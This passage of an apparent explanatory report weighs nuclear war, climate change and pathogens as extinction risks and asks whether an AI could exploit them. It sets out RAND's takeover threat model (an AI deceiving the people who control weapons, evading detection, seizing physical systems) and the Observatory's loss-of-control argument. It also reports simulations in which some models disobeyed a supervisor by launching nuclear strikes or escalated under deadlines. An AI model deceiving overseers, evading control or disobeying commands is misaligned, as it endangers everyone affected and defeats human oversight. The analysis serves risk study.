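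The committee also thought some past studies had assumed implausibly large wars. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It wanted scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets, and said countries were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. In Xia's largest war, every weapon is aimed at an urban target and there are more than twice as many weapons as in the committee's largest scenario, so 5 billion deaths looks more like the upper end of what could happen than the middle. A United Nations panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027.

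### Survivors of a nuclear war

Even if Xia's team is right about the soot, about a billion people would still be alive at the end of the second year after the largest war it modeled. Australia does best, because its wheat grows well enough in the cooler weather, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably receive many hungry refugees. Harvests would be worse in the third and fourth years, so the number of survivors would fall further. Everyone would die only if food also ran out in Australia, in New Zealand and along every coast where people can still fish.

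ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. Toon is more pessimistic and thinks environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a number approaching the world's population. He compares the cooling to what followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, when about three-quarters of known species died out, though he calls that event more extreme. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites research arguing that some people would survive even an impact of that size.

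A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI as the only two of 17 threats that could cause extinction, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* reported that the commission described a war that blocks sunlight and causes widespread famine. Xia's team modelled the same mechanism, and the deaths they projected fall well short of everyone. Extinction would require the survivors to keep dying for years afterwards, and nobody has worked out in comparable detail how that would happen.

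### Warming and its death toll

Climate change kills more gradually, through heat, failed harvests, floods, storms and the spread of diseases such as malaria. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that, under current policies, warming would reach about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels this century. If governments kept all their promises, it expected 2.3 to 2.5°C.

Estimates of deaths from climate change depend on which causes researchers count. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat alone. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that warming of 4.1°C by 2100 would cause 83 million additional deaths over the century, and that warming of 2.4°C would cause about 9 million. He combined published studies of how death rates change with temperature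 and left out war, floods and hunger, so his totals could be much too low.

The Lancet commission found that holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save about 1.89 billion years of healthy life, Asianet Newsable reported. If each death meant the loss of 30 healthy years, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be equivalent to 63 million deaths. The commission and Bressler used different methods, but both results suggest that keeping warming moderate rather than severe would save tens of millions of lives over decades, a number comparable to the deaths in a world war.

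### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

These estimates don't cover the worst possibilities. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* is the concentration in parts per million, the eventual warming is roughly

*S* × log₂(*C* ÷ 280)

because there were about 280 parts per million before industry. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely range of *S* as 2.5 to 4°C, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The value could lie outside that range, and some feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing ground, could add more warming.

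In one model described by ÓhÉigeartaigh, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean broke up at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which added another 8°C of warming. Without that effect, the formula gives between about 5.5 and 9°C at that concentration, so the total would be around 14 to 17°C. The air now contains roughly 430 parts per million, and the level rises by about 3 a year. At that pace it would take almost 300 years to reach 1,300, and the modellers stressed how uncertain the result was.

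In 2022 Luke Kemp, then at the University of Cambridge, and ten colleagues called the worst outcomes of climate change, including human extinction, "dangerously unexplored". "Climate Endgame", their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, didn't claim that extinction was likely, but noted that large disturbances of the carbon cycle had accompanied past mass extinctions and that changes in climate had contributed to the collapse of earlier societies. They also calculated that by 2070, if emissions and populations grew fast, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

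Much of their argument concerns indirect harm. Famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make each other worse, and a society weakened by one might fail when the next arrived. Climate change is therefore a risk multiplier, making other dangers more likely or more severe. For example, a drought could bring two nuclear-armed neighbours closer to war over a river, and no estimate based on temperature alone would include the deaths in that war.

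Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already paid too much attention to extremes. Thousands of papers use a scenario in which the world burns far more coal than now seems plausible, and the critics thought overstating the danger could also do harm. They have a point about the scenario, but studies that assume very high emissions usually estimate the effects on rainfall or crop yields. Kemp and his colleagues wanted to know when governments and food systems would break down, which researchers can know very little about even if they overuse an unrealistic scenario.

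### Why extinction by warming seems remote

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who have both argued that humanity should take extinction far more seriously, conclude that the direct risk from climate change is very low. Warming gives people decades to move, change crops and cut emissions, whereas a nuclear winter could cause famine in its second year. Warming also makes land near the poles more suitable for farming as land in the tropics becomes less so.

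When air is hot and humid enough, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that warming of 11 or 12°C would expose most places where people now live to such heat. Later experiments suggest that people can tolerate somewhat less heat and humidity than they assumed. Warming of 11 or 12°C would be catastrophic, but it is about four times the warming expected under current policies, and it would still leave cooler regions. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was at least 10°C warmer than in preindustrial times, and mammals lived in the Arctic.

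Climate change could kill everyone only if it became far more severe than expected and also prevented people from living in the regions that stayed cool. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that academics still debate whether it could cause collapse or extinction. Kemp and his colleagues' argument for collapse is stronger than any argument for extinction, because collapse doesn't require the whole planet to become uninhabitable.

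### The record of past pandemics

Disease has killed a larger share of humanity than war has. The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within about six years of arriving in 1347. Epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh. Indigenous people had no previous exposure to these diseases, and they suffered conquest, forced labour and hunger at the same time.

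The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. The range is so wide because most of the deaths occurred in places with poor records. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) reports an official COVID-19 death toll of more than 7 million. The World Health Organization compared total deaths with the number expected and put the toll at about 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, which is still less than 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

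A pandemic that killed the same proportion of people as the one in 1918 would now kill between about 80 and 410 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work describing a plausible way this could happen. Other species offer some evidence too, since infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. One of the clearest cases among mammals is a rat that lived only on Christmas Island and had nowhere to escape to, whereas humans live on every continent and on thousands of islands.

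People also differ in their resistance, and they change their behaviour when they see others dying. Even very high infection and death rates would leave many survivors. If a disease infected 90 per cent of humanity and killed 90 per cent of those it infected, 81 per cent would die and about 1.5 billion would live. If both figures were 99 per cent, about 160 million would live, roughly half the population of the United States. If both were 99.9 per cent, about 16 million would live, though scattered and without most of what keeps a modern society going.

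### What deliberate design could change

Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing everyone it infects does not help a germ spread. A person designing a weapon could aim for a combination of properties that evolution does not favour together. This is the main reason researchers treat engineered pathogens as a separate danger from natural ones. It is much less certain that anyone could combine such properties and keep them while the germ multiplied and mutated.

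States have tried to make biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing the treaty that bans them. ÓhÉigeartaigh worries that advances in biology are reducing the money, expertise and equipment needed to make such weapons, so that small groups might eventually be able to cause a global catastrophe. Few groups would want one, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members. It tried and failed to produce a biological weapon, and later killed people with a chemical one.

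A pandemic could also cause a collapse without infecting everybody. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites researchers who describe a hypothetical pandemic so widespread and frightening that the people who run food, water and power supplies stop coming to work. Deaths from failing services would then add to those from disease. He thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios combine one or more pathogens with other factors.

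### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror-image cells before they concluded that nobody should make them.

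The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade the human immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might not respond to reversed shapes. The immune systems of animals and plants might also fail to respond, as might the predators that normally keep bacteria in check. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in many species. The scientists, quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh, called the risk one "of unprecedented scope and scale".

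This would remove some of the limits that protected people in past pandemics. Staying away from the sick would not help much against an organism that lived in the soil. Isolated villages would be safe only until the organism reached them, and by damaging crops it could kill people it never infected. The literature comes closer to a complete account of how extinction could happen for this danger than for any other biological one.

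The danger is also entirely theoretical. The scientists estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. It might grow poorly in the wild because much of the food would have the wrong handedness, although they thought it could find enough to live on. They also pointed out that chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including drugs, without building a living cell. The world would therefore give up little by agreeing never to make one, which is a good reason to act on the warning even if the danger is smaller than they feared.

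### Thorstad's case against extinction by pathogen

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that writers on existential risk have greatly overestimated the danger from engineered pathogens. He says that to threaten human survival, such a pathogen would need an extraordinary combination of properties. It would also have to reach people who have almost no contact with outsiders and overcome whatever doctors and governments did in response. No known pathogen comes close to meeting these conditions.

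Thorstad also doubts that anyone capable would try. A government with the necessary laboratories would be killing its own people, and terrorists usually want something that requires survivors, such as territory or recognition. Groups that want mass death, like Aum Shinrikyo, have so far lacked the skill. Estimating the danger therefore means multiplying the small chance that someone could carry out such an attack by the small chance that they would want to.

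Thorstad also finds little argument behind Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the coming century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made one of the few attempts to calculate the risk in a 2017 paper, relying partly on extrapolation from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. This is weak evidence about an event that would kill 8 billion people, because a curve fitted to events that killed thousands or millions may not continue that far. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

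People who think the danger is larger often decline to explain why in public, because the details might help an attacker. That is responsible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the reasoning. Thorstad is right that secrecy can't count as evidence for their view. But because of that secrecy, a lack of published scenarios is weaker evidence of safety here than for asteroids, where researchers have no reason to hold anything back.

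His argument is strongest against the scenario in which a malicious group releases an altered version of a known disease. It applies less well to mirror bacteria, which would not depend on spreading from person to person and could escape from a laboratory by accident. But they would have to be as invasive as the 38 scientists fear, and nobody can test that safely. On present evidence, an engineered pandemic could plausibly kill more people than any pandemic in history, though no one has shown that a pathogen could cause human extinction.

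### The three hazards compared

The highest published estimate is the fairest guide to the worst credible death toll, but the estimates for the three hazards differ in quality. Xia's team calculated a figure for nuclear war that depends on disputed assumptions about soot, while Bressler's figure for warming leaves out most indirect deaths. There is no accepted figure for engineered pathogens, only the historical record and arguments about how much deadlier a designed pathogen could be.

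| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst credible deaths** | More than 5 billion if the high soot estimates are right; hundreds of millions from explosions alone | About 83 million by 2100 from temperature at 4.1°C; possibly far more through famine and war | Up to about 410 million at the death rate of 1918; billions from an engineered pathogen can't be ruled out |
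| **Speed** | Explosions within hours or days, famine over the next few years | Decades to centuries | Months to years |
| **Precedent** | Two cities in 1945; volcanic cooling, but no nuclear winter | Warming of more than 1°C so far; none this large since farming began | Many natural pandemics; no known mass-casualty pandemic from a designed pathogen |
| **Reversibility** | Most soot clears within about a decade; rebuilding could take much longer | Warming lasts for centuries after emissions stop | Past pandemics faded as people gained immunity; mirror bacteria might never disappear |
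| **Human decisions required** | A few leaders order launches, and others choose to retaliate | Billions of people and many governments keep burning fuel for decades | None for a natural outbreak; a small group could make and release an engineered one, on purpose or by accident |

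## Whether AI could use these weapons and hazards to cause extinction

Nuclear war, climate change and disease would each probably leave survivors if nobody set out to kill everyone. An AI trying to cause human extinction could choose the deadliest version of each hazard, combine them and pursue whoever remained. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examines whether such a plan could succeed.

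Vermeer and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. Vermeer says in Scientific American that they began as sceptics. They also doubted that forecasts of the chance of extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100, were much use to governments. So they asked what an AI would need to cause extinction, and left aside how likely it was to attack.

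### RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear weapons decisions. An AI might deceive the people who control the weapons, with political messages that made a strike seem necessary or with falsified technical data. Or, if safeguards became weak enough, an AI might break into the control systems.

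The team believes that none of the three leads to extinction. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Attacking the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

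That agrees with the studies of nuclear winter, in which about a billion people were still alive two years after the largest war. But that war used 4,400 weapons, and its planners were not trying to maximize soot. An AI that fired every warhead at the most flammable targets would go beyond anything Xia's team modelled, so this verdict depends on extrapolation.

### Pathogens and the last survivors

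In its report, the team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable. Vermeer goes further, writing that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that AI could help to spread it around the world quickly. The claim about design is the hardest part for an outsider to check, and Thorstad's objection applies to it, since no known pathogen comes close to having the necessary properties.

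Even an extremely deadly disease leaves many survivors in a population this large. If *N* is the number of people and *L* is the share of them who die, the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *L*)

With 8 billion people and a death rate of 99.99 per cent, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill

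1 − (5,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000) = 99.99994 per cent

of humanity, sparing one person in 1.6 million. The two percentages look almost the same, but to get from one to the other an attacker would have to kill 795,000 of the 800,000 people who had escaped so far. *L* is also the share of all people, not just of those infected. A disease that killed everyone who caught it would still have to infect all but 5,000 people on Earth.

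Where those 5,000 people lived would matter as much as their number. If they survived at random, a city of 16 million would have about ten survivors, with little hope of finding anyone else. But the people most likely to escape are groups that had cut themselves off together. The Falkland Islands, for instance, have roughly 3,500 inhabitants, who know one another and already keep sheep and catch fish. One or two such places could keep alive the few thousand people Vermeer has in mind.

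This is why he calls isolated communities the key limitation. A disease spreads through contact, and people who see others dying elsewhere will close their harbours and roads. Suppose 100 communities isolate themselves, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of wiping out each one. The chance of wiping out all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each community's fate is independent of the others' and that the attacker tries only once. If the attacker could attack the surviving communities again, with the same chance of success against each, the chance that none was left would rise to about 78 per cent after the second attempt and 99 per cent after the third. Isolation therefore protects people much less well against an attacker that keeps trying than against a single catastrophe. An AI could keep trying only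 if it still had power and working machines after nearly everyone who maintained them had died.

Combining methods would also make extinction easier to cause. The RAND report suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. The combination is much more dangerous if the attacker aims the second blow at survivors of the first, because otherwise the same people would tend to survive both. A remote island that escaped a pandemic, for example, would probably escape the bombing of cities too. Multiplying the death rates of several disasters as if they were unrelated would therefore overstate the number of deaths. By that calculation, three disasters that each killed 99 per cent of people would leave only 8,000 survivors out of 8 billion.

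The paper adds that a small surviving population could die out later in an unrelated disaster. A drought or epidemic that would barely affect humanity today could kill everyone in a group of a few thousand people living in one valley.

### Deliberate warming

Even isolated people would die if the whole planet became uninhabitable. The RAND team concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth too hot for humans.

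The authors called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale, and hide both its purpose and the effects for long enough to finish.

Hiding it would be very difficult. In 2018 scientists reported, from routine air measurements in places as remote as Hawaii, that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer. Later work traced much of it to eastern China. The RAND scenario requires more than 10,000 times that amount. An AI could keep the gas from showing up in air measurements by storing it and releasing it all at the end, but it would then have to hide the factories, raw materials and storage tanks from governments, suppliers and its own workers. This scenario is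 more physically plausible than the other two, but it would be harder to keep secret.

### Four things an AI would need

Across all three scenarios, the RAND team found that an AI would need:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or making chemicals.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
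4. The ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing. But the conditions are probably not independent. An AI that could run the world's chemical plants would probably also be good at persuading people and maintaining machines. So if each condition has a 10 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all four being met is probably higher than 1 in 10,000. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to.

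Whether extinction requires intent, the first condition on RAND's list, is open to question. The RAND report argues that extinction is implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intends it, because nobody could release that much gas or hunt down the last survivors by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as a side effect. They argue that a superintelligence that covered the Earth with factories and power plants for its own purposes would kill people much as builders kill ants, without any hostility. It would still need the other things on RAND's list, including extensive control over the physical world. The aim of causing extinction could also come from a person, in which case the AI's own goals would matter less than whether it obeyed.

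### The Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND analysed the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, by the Observatory's figure, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI could likewise show overwhelming strength, weaken its opponents' ability to resist and take control. It could then cause extinction by any method and over any period it chose.

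Rotterdam shows that people often surrender long before most of them are dead. But the Dutch surrender also depended on a German army that was already fighting in the Netherlands and ready to occupy it, and on the German threat to bomb other cities next. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, so the low death toll in Rotterdam is weak evidence of how hard it would be for software to gain control. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, so its position would be stronger than Germany's, if it could ever get that far.

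The Observatory's best point is about time. RAND calculates how many people would survive a catastrophe, and isolated survivors matter because the attacker may soon be unable to reach them. An AI that already governed everyone could take a census, prevent people from leaving and spend centuries preparing. It could also use human workers until it had machines to replace them, so it would not need to survive without people at first.

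An AI in that position might never kill anyone, though. The Observatory's argument shows that extinction would become possible after a loss of control, but whether it happened would depend on the AI's aims.

The Observatory also objects that RAND examined only three methods of causing extinction, and sees no reason why an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would keep to them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats RAND's results as proof of safety. But an appeal to unknown methods can't be tested, and the Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove its scenario. One reader commented that the Observatory's reply should have offered a concrete counterexample. Another said it had shifted the discussion away from RAND's deliberately narrow question.

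Some of RAND's reasoning also applies to methods nobody has thought of. Whatever an AI used, it would have to affect every inhabited place, or keep returning to those it had missed, while people reacted. A new technology might make this much easier, but the AI would still have to reach everyone.

The two sides answer different questions. RAND asked whether an AI could use three known hazards to kill every human, and found serious obstacles in each case. The Observatory gave a plausible account of why a loss of control could eventually end in extinction. That account assumes an AI capable of seizing control, and the *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that current systems were not capable of this. Axios lists what would have to improve, including long-term planning, concealment, access to real-world systems and resistance to being shut down.

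Vermeer does not think the danger justifies halting AI, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory considers waiting irresponsible. It points out that RAND took two of the nuclear routes seriously, deceiving the people in charge and taking control without authorisation, and dismissed them as extinction risks only because some people would survive. Vermeer's recommendations include having fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group.

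### How much AI helps people with biology

AI could make these hazards worse long before it could carry out a plan of its own. So far, it has had little effect on the climate beyond the emissions from making and powering its computers, which are very different from the deliberate release that RAND imagined. Researchers have studied AI's effects on biology and nuclear decisions much more closely than its effects on the climate.

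Biology researchers try to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person at a task. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

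The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was harmless. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner on average. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74,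 which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The benefit was small partly because the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and the participants, who were beginners, couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a skilled person's hands move. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

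The trial makes a huge benefit to beginners from AI unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models it tested are also now more than a year old, and the beginners had only four hours of training in how to use them.

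The real task is harder than the trial in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials without attracting attention. They did the steps separately and never had to combine them into one project. Even someone who succeeded at every step would have made a known virus, which is much easier than designing one that could threaten human survival.

Experts are the greater concern because they can recognise a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice. Anthropic's safety assessments distinguish between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In May 2025 the company put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June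 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

CB-2 is the more relevant threshold because existing pathogens could not cause extinction. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its finding that the model fell short of CB-2 deserves independent checking. Its admission that the model could help skilled attackers is more credible because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate that danger.

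### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI could affect nuclear decisions without any connection to a missile. RAND (2020) described workshops in which experts considered an AI that only advised people on whether to escalate a conflict. Some worried most that an enemy would deceive the AI. Researchers have since had language models play advisers or national leaders in imaginary crises.

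*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate and the rest about controlling or acquiring nuclear weapons. Eight models had to choose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers asked every model each version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

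The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and on 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues didn't put the scenarios to human experts, so the results don't show whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent.

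The wording of a test can greatly change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which one side had nuclear weapons and the other couldn't retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without launching, yet five of the nine models launched in most or all of their runs. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, where it more often mentioned the moral consequences in its reasoning.

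Touchent designed the game so that launching was the best move, so the high launch rates don't show what the models would advise a real government to do. The effect of language is more worrying. A government that tested an AI adviser only in English could be wrong about how it would behave in another language, and other details that nobody thought to test could also change its behavior.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned longer were not safer.

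For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games of up to 40 turns each. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side carried out tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited and aimed mainly at military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which hit the enemy's homeland. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession.

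Models launched all-out nuclear attacks three times, but only one was deliberate. In the other two cases, a model chose a lesser action and the game escalated it by accident. Every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidental escalation, to represent mistakes and breakdowns in communication. Human leaders who came close to all-out war have also faced this danger.

Payne's figure of 95 per cent is a share of games, while the figure of less than 2 per cent from Jensen and colleagues is a share of individual choices. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, so an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one. The game's design explains some of the remaining gap, because the side that escalated further generally gained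 territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about every result.

His finding about deadlines matters more for safety than the overall rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in games with no time limit and lost all of them. When it faced defeat by a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons on a large scale and won three-quarters of its games. A model that passed a safety test without a deadline might therefore behave differently in a real crisis, when leaders could have only minutes to decide.

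### False alarms and human control of launch

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

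Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But the incident shows how easily false data could bring people closer to nuclear war, even with no AI involved and nobody intending to deceive them. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had run a training program on the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

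AI could make such errors more or less likely. It could compare many sensors faster than a person can and recognise that sunlight was causing the signal. It could also report a false attack with great confidence, or persuade leaders that they had less time to check than they did. An attacker could use AI to produce convincing data and create a false alarm, the kind of deception that RAND considered a serious risk. The simulations don't settle which effect would be larger, because they mainly test how models respond to a crisis, not how well they detect a false one.

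Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

These commitments are useful because they reject the most direct route, in which a machine orders the launch, but they are hard to verify, since no state will let its rivals inspect its command systems. They also apply to the final decision and may not restrict what AI does beforehand. A president could keep sole authority to launch while relying on AI to interpret the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the options. To catch an error like the one in 1979, the president would need a source of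 information that didn't depend on the same AI, and enough time to consult it.

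## Whether AI could keep running without people

An AI that caused a nuclear war or a deadly pandemic might not outlast its victims for long, because people keep it running. RAND lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and one of them is the ability to operate without human maintenance. No AI has this ability yet, which some people find reassuring.

### The dependence argument

Their reasoning goes like this:

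1. AI needs electricity, computer chips and repairs.
2. People supply all of these.
3. An AI that killed everyone would therefore soon stop running.
4. A capable AI would know this and refrain.

Any AI that runs on computers will need electricity, chips and repairs, but robots might one day supply them. Without people or such robots, how soon an AI stopped running would depend on which supply failed first and whether the AI had prepared. Its need for people would deter it from killing them only if it planned ahead, wanted to keep running and correctly judged what it needed.

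### How long the electricity would last

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. About 55 large nuclear reactors running all year without a break would produce that much. The IEA puts data centres' share of the world's electricity demand at 1.5 per cent. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50 per cent more electricity than in 2024, and the IEA expects all data centres together to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

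Suppose gas-fired power stations supply a site that draws a steady 946 megawatts, about as much as the largest AI data centres now running. In a day the site uses

0.946 gigawatts × 24 hours = 22.7 gigawatt-hours

of electricity. If the power stations turn half of the energy in the gas into electricity, they burn 22.7 ÷ 0.5, or about 45 gigawatt-hours of fuel energy a day. A large tanker of liquefied gas carries roughly 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so the site would burn a shipload about every three weeks.

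Some American developers are building gas-fired generators beside their data centres because grid connections take so long. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than a site uses, or about 1,230 to 1,610 megawatts for this site. On-site generators would protect it from a grid failure but not from a gas pipeline failure.

In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una gives informal estimates of how long power stations would run if their staff vanished. The piece answers a reader's question about a zombie film and draws on months Una spent in control rooms around the world and on the opinions of other engineers.

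| Power station | Time it might run without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours in many cases | Nobody refills the coal bunkers or answers the alarms |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | The pipeline loses pressure, or a fault goes unrepaired |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | The reactor shuts down when it needs a response from an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment fails, usually long before the water runs out |

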